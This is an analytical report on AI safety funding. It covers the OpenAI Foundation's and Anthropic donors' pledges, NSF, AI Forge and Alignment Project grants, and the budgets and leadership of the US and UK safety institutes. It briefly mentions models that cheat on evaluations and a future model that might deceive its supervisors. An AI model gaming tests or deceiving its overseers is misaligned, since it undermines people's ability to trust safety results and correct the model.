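The OpenAI Foundation could become the field's second-largest funder, but outsiders know very little about its safety grants. In June 2026 Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the foundation's AI resilience programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants and would announce them soon. It had not published a list by 1 November, and none seems to have appeared since.

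Only part of the $130 million will pay for AI safety research. The programme covers cybersecurity, defences against engineered pandemics, AI's effects on young people, and what the foundation calls AI model safety, which includes alignment research and independent institutions to evaluate models. Zaremba did not say how much each area will get. The foundation's $25 billion pledge covers life sciences as well as resilience, and Zaremba gave no timetable for it beyond "in the years ahead".

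The foundation also expected to invest more than $1 billion across several programmes in the year from June. That target counts all approved grant agreements, whether or not the foundation has paid them. Some of its earlier grants had little to do with AI risk. In December 2025 it announced $40.5 million for 208 US nonprofits doing work such as technology training for young people and mental health support for veterans, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025).

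A staff shortage may explain some of the delay. Manifund could find only three named people on the resilience team, which the foundation described in August as still small. The foundation is hiring a programme officer for AI model safety, but researchers have no way to apply for a grant.

The foundation could probably still keep its $25 billion promise if OpenAI lost value. Its stake was worth roughly $130 billion in December 2025 and would have to fall by about four-fifths before it was worth less than the promised amount. But selling so many shares in a falling market would be difficult, and the foundation might well slow its grants long before its stake fell that far.

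### Anthropic's shares

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. The company, its employees and its founders have all promised shares to charity. The table shows the value of these promises at the 23 November closing price of $87.64 a share, based on figures from Canelakes.

| Promise | Value ($ billion) | Who decides where it goes | When it can start to move |
|---|---|---|---|
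| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 74 | Anthropic | No timetable |
| Employees' pledges and the company's matching shares | 70 | Employees, at least for their own shares | Spring 2027 for many of them |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | 118 | Each founder | From about May 2027, with the rest by November 2027 |

The Public Benefit Fund, a company that Anthropic owns outright, received 5% of Anthropic's shares, and the board may add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises by half above a set level. Outside safety researchers will probably receive little from it. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), research on AI safety and interpretability has commercial value as well as public benefit, so Anthropic does that work inside the company. The fund is for spending that does not fit there, such as large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments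 to groups like workers who lose out from AI.

Employees' giving looks more promising for AI safety. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme that matches the shares they pledge, at three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. Many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. Even then, they can put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account from which they recommend grants later. These funds have no annual payout requirement, so the money could stay there for years.

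The founders' pledge is the largest of these sources and the least certain. In its filing for investors, Anthropic describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable, with the timing and recipients still open. The founders have promised 80% of their wealth throughout, but the estimated value of that share has risen sharply. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of about $3.7 billion for each of the seven founders, which would make the pledge worth about $21 billion. By October the figure was nearly $80 billion (Sataua, 2026), and at the November offering price it was $112 billion.

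No public total exists for what Anthropic's founders and staff have already given to charities, or to AI safety groups in particular. Adam Nash, who runs a donor-advised fund company that works with Anthropic, says that people in AI are giving now, but his company benefits when they do. In October, Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic had shown prospective investors a non-cash expense for its charitable commitments. That expense does not measure how much charities have received.

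AI safety will also have to compete with other causes. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) describes global health and animal welfare groups preparing for the same donors. The US treasury secretary has said that at least one Anthropic founder will soon donate to a government savings programme for children. But AI safety would need only a small share. One percent of the $144 billion that the company and its employees have promised would be $1.44 billion, more than three-quarters of all private giving to AI safety expected in 2026.

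Forecasts of the total are very rough. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Spending a tenth of that each year would provide nearly $40 billion for all causes. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger said he had basically no idea how much of this Coefficient might handle, because Anthropic's donors are many separate individuals. Even so, Coefficient is encouraging its grantees to expand before the money arrives.

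### When several funders own the same shares

Having several funders protects an organisation much less if they would all lose money at the same time. A hypothetical nonprofit gets $2.5 million a year from each of four donors. Each donor has a one-in-ten chance of losing half their wealth in a given year, and would then halve their grant. The table shows the chance of each level of income for the nonprofit when the donors' fortunes are independent, and when all four own AI shares that rise and fall together.

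| Nonprofit's income for the year | Donors with unrelated wealth | Donors who all own AI shares |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 66% | 90% |
| $8.75 million | 29% | 0% |
| $6.25 million or $7.5 million | 5% | 0% |
| $5 million | 0.01% | 10% |

Average income is $9.5 million whether or not the donors own the same kind of shares, but the risk of income falling by half is a thousand times higher if they do. A nonprofit that spends $10 million a year and has $5 million in reserve could last four years if one of its four donors halved their grant, but only one year if all four did.

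Real donors fall between these extremes. On 23 November, technology shares jumped when Nvidia reinstated Huang, and the Nasdaq rose by about 6%, but Anthropic's shares fell by 1.4%. That was only one day, and a general loss of confidence in AI would presumably hurt both companies.

The value of promised donations can change quickly. Promises from Anthropic and its employees fell in value from about $156 billion on the company's first day of trading, a Thursday, to $144 billion at the close on the following Monday. That $12 billion drop is more than six times all the private giving to AI safety expected this year. No grantee lost anything, because the money was not yet available, but a nonprofit that had hired people in the hope of receiving some of it would have had good reason to worry.

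Donors can reduce this risk by selling their AI shares and buying other assets, but Anthropic's founders and most of its employees cannot do that yet. The Public Benefit Fund also depends on the share price, because its board can add shares only after the price has risen. A fall in AI shares could also reduce the companies' own gifts, and researchers who lost that support would then apply to foundations that also had less to give.

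Donors may still have good reason to keep their AI shares. If AI progresses faster than expected, the shares will probably rise, and donors will have more to spend just when safety research is most urgent. If progress stalls, they will have less to spend, but the research will also be less urgent. This reasoning holds only if share prices rise and fall with the danger from AI. An accident or sudden regulation could make the shares fall while making safety research more urgent.

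FTX's failure put past grants at risk as well as future ones, whereas a fall in Anthropic's share price would not normally oblige anyone to return money. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare nonprofit, told Pollard that effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their donations) have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. Having several funders will not help much if the new ones all depend on the same few companies. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how highly investors value those companies.

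### Influence on questions and findings

Company money might lead researchers to soften their findings or to study different questions. The best evidence on findings comes from medicine, where a Cochrane review led by Andreas Lundh (2017) found that studies of drugs and medical devices were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions when the manufacturer sponsored them. AI safety seems to have no comparable evidence, partly because companies have made so few grants. The medical result probably applies best to evaluations, in which an outsider tests a company's product, and least to mathematical theory.

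It is easier to see how company money could affect which questions researchers study. OpenAI argues that AI companies are best placed to do research that needs the newest models and a lot of compute, and that outsiders should explore ideas that don't fit a company's plans. The Alignment Project supports work in fields such as game theory, cryptography and cognitive science. This division of labour is sensible, but it means OpenAI is paying outsiders for work that is unlikely to expose faults in its products. The embedded assessments partly address that concern, since their purpose is to examine those products.

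The OpenAI Foundation has a more obvious conflict of interest. Its four areas of resilience work aim to make AI safer while companies continue to develop it, whereas Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits, veto committees and off-switches for AI. A strict speed limit would probably reduce the value of OpenAI, and with it the foundation's wealth. The foundation therefore has a reason to avoid such proposals, although there is no evidence that it has rejected any for that reason. A financial interest in AI doesn't necessarily stop a funder from supporting restrictions. Tallinn probably has large AI investments, and Anthropic pays a group that campaigns for rules on the AI industry.

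Donors can keep influence over a company after giving away most of their shares. Anthropic's seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and each can keep a say in how those votes are used after giving away 98% of their shares. A nonprofit that criticised Anthropic might therefore be criticising a company that its own donor helps to control. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees are less of a worry because they choose their charities separately, so a group that offended one could still hope for money from another.

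Some company gifts come with written guarantees. In November 2026 OpenAI committed $2 million to a research network on AI and children. The research teams keep control of their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). Terms like these protect the findings of the current study, but researchers may still worry about the next grant. OpenAI also decided in advance what the money was for, which its *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* describes as developing tools to measure AI's risks and opportunities for young people.

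Funders can also give up their own financial interest, as Coefficient does by donating its AI and biosecurity shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, though the malaria charity now bears the risk that the shares will be worth much less. Moskovitz and Tuna, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. However, if the nonprofit pays for grants with those shares, its budget will still depend on Anthropic's success.

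The Astralis Foundation goes further and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy. It pools gifts from well over a dozen donors, none of whom dominates. It is considering work on the oversight of AI companies, where its independence would be especially useful. By August it had raised more than $60 million for 2026 and was aiming for about $100 million. It does not appear to refuse money from outside investors who own AI shares, so a crash in those shares could still reduce its income.

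Astralis has raised a substantial sum without the industry's money, though its target for 2026 is only a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit. If every funder refused industry money, AI safety groups would lose their best chance of a large new source of funding, including gifts from AI company employees who may know more than most donors about the risks.

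## Government grants to outside researchers

Researchers who don't want to depend on Coefficient or the AI industry can apply for public money. Governments have offered little for AI safety so far, mostly through programmes that ran once, and some of the money came from the same private funders. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended $5 million for the US National Science Foundation's main AI safety programme, which had a total budget of $20 million. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the money for the UK-led Alignment Project.

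### From budget request to award

NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme funded research on keeping AI systems safe in unfamiliar or extreme conditions. The table covers its first round of grants, and the deadlines come from NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023).

| Step | When it happened | Who can change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The president sends Congress a budget request | March 2022 | The president |
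| Congress passes the appropriation | December 2022 | Congress, or the president by veto |
| NSF publishes the call for proposals | 27 February 2023 | NSF's leaders, who choose the topics |
| Researchers submit proposals | By 26 May 2023 | The researchers |
| Reviewers advise and NSF staff select | Summer and autumn 2023 | NSF staff and, since August 2025, political appointees |
| Universities spend the money | Up to four years | NSF, which can suspend or end a grant |
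| Researchers apply for more | When a new call opens | Everyone above |

About 19 months passed between the budget request and the announcement of the first awards in October 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the middle of that period. Applicants waited only about five months after the deadline, which is normal for NSF, but the money depended on decisions politicians had made before most people had used a chatbot.

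Congress often approves agency budgets late. The US fiscal year starts on 1 October, but Congress did not settle the 2025 budget until March 2025 or NSF's 2026 budget until January 2026. In the meantime, agencies run on temporary funding and tend to be cautious about new awards.

Political appointees now have more say over individual grants. In August 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to have senior appointees review discretionary awards, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a background paper for a hearing. In April 2026 Trump dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which oversees NSF and approves its largest awards. The seats were still empty in July. An ordinary AI safety grant is far too small to go before the board, so the appointee review probably matters more to safety researchers.

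### What became of NSF's safety programme

NSF planned to make about nine awards a year for two years. The smaller grants were worth up to $800,000 over three years, and the larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. That is long enough to cover most of a doctorate. Employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

The first round paid $10.9 million to 11 projects. The work NSF lists includes self-driving cars, home robots and power grids. Only two projects, one led by Harvard and the other by UCLA with the University of Illinois, were mainly about AI systems that generate text or other content. The call excluded research on defending AI systems against attackers. A group studying whether a chatbot might deceive its users could have applied, but most of the money went to an older kind of safety engineering.

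NSF had set only two deadlines, the second in January 2024, and has since archived the call. The programme ended as planned. A four-year grant from the second round could run into 2028, so some students will still be using the money long after their professors could last apply for more. The programme's $10 million a year was small beside NSF's other AI work. The agency invests over $700 million a year in the field, according to its AI page, which was renamed *Super Intelligence* after an executive order in September 2026 told agencies to adopt that term.

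### Requested and enacted budgets

The president's budget request can be a poor guide to what Congress will provide. For 2026, the Trump administration asked for about $3.9 billion for NSF, well under half of the $9.06 billion the agency had in 2025. Congress gave it $8.75 billion, a cut of about 3%. The administration then asked for $3.96 billion for 2027, which would be a 55% cut.

NSF estimates that under the 2027 request it would fund 7% of competitive proposals, down from 18%. A professor who submitted one proposal a year with average odds would wait about fourteen years for a grant on average, instead of five or six. AI would do better than most subjects because the request includes $655 million for it, which is less than in 2025 but a much smaller cut than the one to NSF as a whole. The House Science Committee gives no separate figure for AI safety.

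A budget request can do harm even if Congress rejects it, because universities decide in the spring how many doctoral students to admit for the autumn. In both years they had to decide without knowing whether NSF would soon have $9 billion or $4 billion. A cautious department would have admitted fewer students, and Congress could not reverse that by approving more money the following January.

An appropriation doesn't guarantee that researchers get the money. *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026) reports that new grants had "slowed to a trickle" by May 2026, four months after Congress largely protected the agency's budget.

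### The terminations of 2025

NSF began ending grants early in April 2025. *Updates on priorities* (NSF, 2025) states that the agency was terminating awards that did not fit its priorities, including those on diversity, environmental justice and misinformation. Researchers could not appeal to the agency, because it was not accusing them of doing anything wrong. Universities could claim back only costs from before the termination date, so they had to cover any salaries after that date. NSF also returned some new proposals that reviewers had already assessed.

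Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, lost a National Science Foundation (NSF) grant for research on AI literacy more than a year before it was due to end. Miller and Zimmer (2025) reported in the New York Times that Fiesler had thought it the safest of three NSF grants and suspected it was terminated because its summary contained the word "misinformation". The research was about AI but not about preventing serious harm from it. By late May the NSF had terminated over 1,700 grants, including 800 in science education and nearly 300 in the social and behavioural sciences, according to the American Educational Research Association's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025).

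NSF did not include technical AI safety among the subjects it listed, but researchers could also lose grants because of where they worked. Nearly 200 of the terminated grants were at Harvard. At the end of July the government suspended 280 NSF grants at UCLA, including 65 in computer science worth a total of $32.5 million, according to Shan (2025), in *NSF Grant Suspensions at UCLA total $90M lost in value*. The two generative AI projects in the safety programme were also at Harvard and UCLA. It is unclear whether either project lost its grant, but the cuts at both universities were so broad that at least one probably did.

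Courts undid much of this. About two weeks after the UCLA suspensions, a federal judge ordered NSF to restore the grants, and in September another judge ruled that the government had acted unlawfully in cutting Harvard's. But restoring a grant does not bring back a postdoc who has taken another job. To fill some of the gap, Harvard set aside an extra $250 million for research, and its Faculty of Arts and Sciences offered to cover 80% of operating costs on terminated grants for tenure-track professors, along with tuition and stipends for affected graduate students, according to Harvard Magazine's *What Research Is at Risk in Harvard’s Federal Funding Cuts?* (2025). Few universities could match that offer, and even with it, a laboratory with operating costs of $300,000 a year would have had to find $60,000.

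The most complete count of cancelled US science grants comes from Grant Witness, a database that two researchers started in March 2025. According to Physics Today's *A crowdsourced database tracks US science grant cancellations*, they built it from court filings, official lists and reports by scientists who had lost grants. The NSF grants still terminated as of June 2026 had $762 million unspent when the disruption began (Scott, 2026, *NSF grant data update*).

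Recent disruptions are harder to track. In April 2026 NSF suspended 18 grants at Berkeley, saying that researchers had not properly disclosed foreign funding. The researchers said they had received none. According to Newsday, NSF cited money from China in only one of the suspensions; in others it cited countries such as France, Sweden and Japan. A suspension is not a final decision, so it does not appear in public grant records even if it lasts indefinitely. As of May, NSF had also not updated its own list of terminated grants for almost a year. Ross notes that two of the 18 grants had already been terminated in 2025 and restored by a court, so anyone working on those two projects had lost their funding twice in about a year.

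### AI Forge

AI Forge, which NSF runs with DARPA and CAISI, is the closest thing the US now has to a successor to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Its topics, such as control (keeping an AI system within set limits even if it misbehaves), are closer to AI safety researchers' concerns than most of the 2023 projects were. But its stated purpose is national security, and DARPA's *AI Forge* says the research should speed up AI use by industry and federal agencies.

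AI Forge's terms suit teams that are ready to start at once. In June 2026 the programme's manager described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year (Marge (2026), in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*). The first call capped funding at $1.5 million for twelve months. NSF's safety programme had the same cap per project but allowed up to four years to spend the money. The AI Forge cap includes the university's overheads, so if a university charged 50% on top of direct costs, the team would have at most $1 million for salaries and travel, with computing power provided separately.

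Several organisations have to agree before a team is funded. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, collects five-page abstracts and passes them to a council of government sponsors. The council invites some teams to pitch their ideas and chooses the winners, and Riverside then negotiates a contract with each university. Because NSF's approval alone is not enough, a change of priorities at the Pentagon could presumably end the programme even if Congress protected NSF.

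According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, each university may submit only one abstract per call, so Berkeley, which has several groups working on AI safety, can submit no more than a university with none. The lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident, and foreign team members need approval before the pitch stage. That is an obstacle in a field where many doctoral students at American universities come from abroad.

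AI Forge expects to issue calls for proposals about every six months, so a team whose year is running out may be able to apply again with a new idea, but the rules don't guarantee renewals. In August 2026 the website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects, so it is too early to say whether AI Forge can keep a research group together for longer than a year. A professor could sensibly use it to pay an experienced postdoc for a year, but relying on it to admit a doctoral student would be risky.

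### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and foundations. The coalition included Canada's AI safety institute and Amazon Web Services, which offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

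Applicants had six weeks to send a short first application. UK AISI planned to shortlist within a week, give shortlisted teams four weeks with one of its researchers to improve their proposals, and decide by 19 November (UK government's *The Alignment Project*). It announced the winners three months later, on 20 February 2026, though it may have told them earlier. The process still took less than seven months from launch to announcement, compared with eight from NSF's call to its first awards.

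Applications far exceeded the available funding. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 (UK AI Security Institute, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). An earlier UK AISI scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, was just as competitive, with 20 awards from over 300 applications (UK AI Security Institute). These rates are close to the 7% that NSF expects if Congress accepts the 2027 request, although a short first application takes much less work than a full NSF proposal.

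By February the pool had grown to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project, with grants ranging from £50,000 to £1 million. The totals do not separate public money from private, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the funding would remain if the companies and foundations withdrew.

The Alignment Project seems to have been good at attracting people from other fields. Its grantees include Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, economists at Yale and MIT who are applying theories of incentives and information to the control of AI, and Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are trying to make AI training more predictable. Professors like these have permanent jobs and can return to their old subjects when the grant ends, so a one-off grant carries little personal risk for them, but they may work on AI safety only briefly.

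When it announced the grants, the government said a second round would open in the summer (UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). In March the project's website still listed summer as the expected reopening date (UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*). By August UK AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run other academic grant programmes (UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*). UK AISI did not explain the change on the site. Existing grants were not affected, but people who had planned to apply lost out, especially the 41 shortlisted teams that had spent weeks on full proposals and might have tried again.

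UK AISI's other schemes are not close substitutes for the Alignment Project. The Systemic Safety Grants have closed to applications. The Challenge Fund, launched in March 2025, awards £50,000 to £200,000, so its largest grant is a fifth of the Alignment Project's maximum. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* sets out a timetable of eight to ten weeks from application to decision, which is quick for a government. But the fund normally pays monthly in arrears, once the recipient has reported on its progress. A university can easily wait for the money, but a small nonprofit with two months of runway might struggle to pay its staff in the meantime.

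The project's initial £15 million was a large sum for alignment research at the time. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared it with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), the news site's main funder, had spent on technical alignment and oversight the previous year. (Coefficient's own figure of $46 million for that year covers a wider range of technical safety work.) At the exchange rate Transformer used, the final £27 million is about $36 million, or 2% of the private giving expected in 2026. Private money has grown so quickly that the lack of a second round makes little difference to the field's total funding, though it matters much more to an economist or mathematician who has no contacts among private funders and would look for a public call first.

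### What happens when a grant is interrupted

No good study has measured what happens to AI safety researchers when public funding stops. The best evidence comes from US biomedical research, where the National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps detailed records of its grants.

In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt, Perlman and colleagues (2024) studied people in laboratories that relied on a single R01, the standard NIH research grant. They linked universities' payment records to tax and census data, then compared changes in employment between staff whose laboratory went more than 30 days without funding before its grant was renewed and staff whose funding continued.

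An interruption in funding raised the chance that someone was no longer working in the US by 40%, from about 7.5% to 10.5%. About half of the additional people seem to have left the country for good, and those pushed out of work were 90% less likely to publish in a given year. The effects were larger for graduate students and postdocs. People who kept working in the US earned 20% less than colleagues whose funding had continued. All of these laboratories eventually got their money, so terminating a grant could well do more damage.

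Tham's earlier paper, *Science, Interrupted* (2023), found that laboratories cut spending when a grant renewal was late, and that those with other grants were better protected. The latter is the most practical result for a safety group, because a second grant can help even when it is too small to replace the first.

*Early-Career Setback and Future Career Impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared nearly 1,200 junior scientists whose NIH proposals scored just above or just below the funding threshold between 1990 and 2005. Narrowly missing funding predicted a more than 10% chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system. Those who stayed later produced more highly cited work than the narrow winners. Part of this difference arose because weaker researchers were more likely to give up, but the study concluded that this could not explain all of it.

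Winning a grant may also add less research than expected. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) made a similar comparison using NIH applications from 1980 to 2000 and found that a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only about one extra publication over five years, an increase of 7%. One likely reason is that many unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere.

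### How far this applies to AI safety

AI safety researchers have better job alternatives than most biologists. A postdoc who can run experiments on large language models could probably find a job at an AI company, often at several times a university salary, and so is unlikely to see the same 20% fall in earnings. But the university could lose more, because a biologist with nowhere better to go may wait three months for a delayed grant renewal, while an interpretability researcher with an offer from Anthropic has little reason to wait. The effect on the research depends on whether the new employer lets that person continue it.

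Students from abroad have fewer options, because their visas may tie them to a university and an employer would have to sponsor them. For this group, the finding that many people left the US after an interruption therefore seems more likely to hold than the finding on pay.

Private money could cover most gaps cheaply. If a professor's two postdocs and three students cost $40,000 a month in total, covering a three-month delay would cost $120,000, a trivial amount for a field that expects well over $1 billion this year. But finding a funder in time is difficult. An answer from one of Coefficient's open calls can take three months, and by then the gap might be over and the postdocs gone. A professor whom private funders already know is much better placed than one who has only held public grants.

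Replacing public money with private money can also change the research. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), Babina, He, Howell and colleagues followed researchers at 22 US universities whose narrow fields had large, temporary cuts in federal funding. Private funding rose but made up for only part of the loss. The researchers published less and patented more, and private companies owned more of the patents. Patents are a minor worry in AI safety because donors mostly want results published, but a safety researcher who turned to an AI company for money or a job might face limits on what they could publish.

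## Government AI safety institutes and changes of political priority

Staff at a government safety institute depend on political decisions about what the institute is for, who runs it, and whether it may publish its findings, as well as about its funding. A university researcher with a government grant mostly has to worry about funding. The US and UK institutes both date from November 2023, and politicians have since treated them very differently.

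| | CAISI (US) | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10 million a year, or about $15 million with a loan | Roughly $80–90 million a year |
| Mandate | Changed in June 2025, with less emphasis on safety and more on innovation | Narrowed in February 2025 to serious risks with security implications |
| Leadership | Two directors gone in 2026, and an acting director since July | Interim director appointed in September 2025 |
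| Publication | Reported order in June 2026 to pause reports on AI models | No known order to stop |

### Budgets

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. President Trump signed the law setting its 2026 budget on 23 January, almost four months into the fiscal year (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research, including up to $10 million for CAISI, Federal Budget IQ reported. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's funding slightly above that limit, at $11 million.

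CAISI also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising government technology. That brings its total funding this year to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. About a third of this year's funding is borrowed, and CAISI will need to replace that money when the loan ends. For comparison, Coefficient Giving's latest grant to Epoch AI averages nearly $23 million a year.

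The Trump administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $28 million in 2027 while cutting NIST's laboratory funding from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, or about 14%. A House committee proposed slightly less for the laboratories, $725.4 million. CAISI could more than double in size, but it relies on other parts of NIST to help write guidelines and standards, and those parts could shrink. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations, including UC Berkeley and the software company Workday, had asked Congress in April to increase funding for both CAISI and NIST.

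The previous year, the administration made a much harsher request, to cut NIST's budget by $325 million, but a House panel refused, MeriTalk reported. NIST's total budget for 2026 rose to $1.85 billion, but $663 million of that was for projects, many outside NIST, that members of Congress had chosen, and the agency's own laboratories lost $13 million.

NIST's staff has shrunk much faster than its budget. It lost over 700 positions in the first year of Trump's second term through resignations and other departures, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The Information Technology Laboratory, which sets standards for computing and security, lost about 89 people and had 289 left, a drop of nearly a quarter. One of its managers said his team had still shortened its queue of encryption products awaiting approval, but would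 have done much better without the losses.

There is no public figure for how many of the 700 worked at CAISI. The Associated Press reports departures from the centre but doesn't count them, so the NIST figure is a poor guide to how many AI testers the government has lost.

UK AISI is much better funded than CAISI. CAISI's $10 million is about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Transformer, which gives CAISI's budget as $15 million, reports that UK AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The two ratios imply a UK budget of $80–90 million (about £60–67 million), which fits the £66 million a year usually quoted. UK AISI also has nearly twice as much money per employee as CAISI, though it spends some of it on grants to outsiders.

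UK AISI can also plan further ahead than CAISI, which depends on Congress for its funding every year. The UK government's 2025 spending review set departments' day-to-day budgets for three years, up to March 2029. Ministers can still move money within a department or reopen the settlement, but a three-year budget makes it easier to promise new recruits that their jobs will still exist in two years.

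Special pay arrangements help safety institutes recruit staff. UK AISI's job advertisements have offered most technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000, made up of a civil service salary and a technical allowance. The allowance lets the institute exceed normal government pay without promoting everyone to a senior grade. AI companies still pay far more, so the allowance probably works best for attracting people who already want to work in government.

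### Mandates

The US institute began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

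The centre kept testing models, although observers had expected it to turn from AI safety to speeding up AI development. In May 2026 it announced new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Much of the technical work therefore continued even though the president and the centre's name and stated purpose had changed.

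The centre changed its name again in 2026, when the administration adopted the term "super intelligence". According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models and represents the US against what the administration considers burdensome regulation abroad.

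The word "demonstrable" could matter to safety researchers, because it is easier to demonstrate that a model can break into a computer network than that a future model might deceive the people supervising it. However, the centre has not kept to a narrow reading. Its research blog covers models that cheat on evaluations, which affects whether anyone can trust safety test results.

The centre's position weakened in June 2026, even though its duties had not changed. An executive order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. Some officials thought this gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to the Wall Street Journal. CISA was an odd choice if the aim was to add capacity, because it has lost about a third of its staff (Brennan Center,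 *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy*, 2026).

UK ministers also narrowed their institute's mandate. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the renamed AI Security Institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He set up a team on criminal misuse and left bias and freedom of speech to other parts of his department.

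Kyle kept the institute's remit broader than misuse by people, writing that the government also had to consider dangers from AI models themselves, even though nobody yet knew their full extent. Less than six months later, UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, which funds outside research on that problem. The new name probably made it harder to study bias at the institute, but the government remained interested in alignment.

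### Leadership

CAISI had three leaders between April and July 2026. The first, Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, left after four days. A Commerce official told Mitchell that the department had decided to move in a different direction and chose Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported instead that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

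Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time because it had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Commerce gave no reason, but the Post's account seems more convincing because it explains why the department would change its mind so quickly.

Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*, but the department did not mention this when it introduced Fall in April as the centre's next director. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on a House committee on China, suggested in a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) that the White House had forced Fall out. But Khanna also wrote that Fall resigned, and he offered no evidence of pressure.

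Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head of CAISI. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by 8 November. Raman was therefore still running both the centre and NIST, which had a budget of more than $1 billion.

Some of the centre's work continued despite the changes in leadership. Three days after the news of Fall's resignation, CAISI and UK AISI released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Staff had presumably done most of the work while Fall was still there, but they finished it without a permanent director. A longer vacancy could do more damage, because an acting head with another full-time job has less time to recruit people or defend the centre in disputes with other agencies.

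UK AISI has also lacked a permanent director. In September 2025 it appointed an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the UK's communications intelligence agency. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, which gives the institute direct access to the top of government whoever is director. Since the interim director's appointment, the institute has lost its chief scientist and several alignment researchers.

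### Permission to publish

In June 2026 Trump administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the new executive order. The Wall Street Journal reported this from unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. CAISI could still test models and share results inside government.

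There is a reasonable case for keeping some results secret. A detailed report on how a model breaks into computer systems could help criminals as well as defenders, and the administration was worried about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do. But these concerns would be a better reason for removing dangerous details than for pausing whole reports.

Some of the objections came from Trump's own party. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science director asking them to let CAISI publish as much as possible. Budd argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports had shown American businesses the security flaws in Chinese models.

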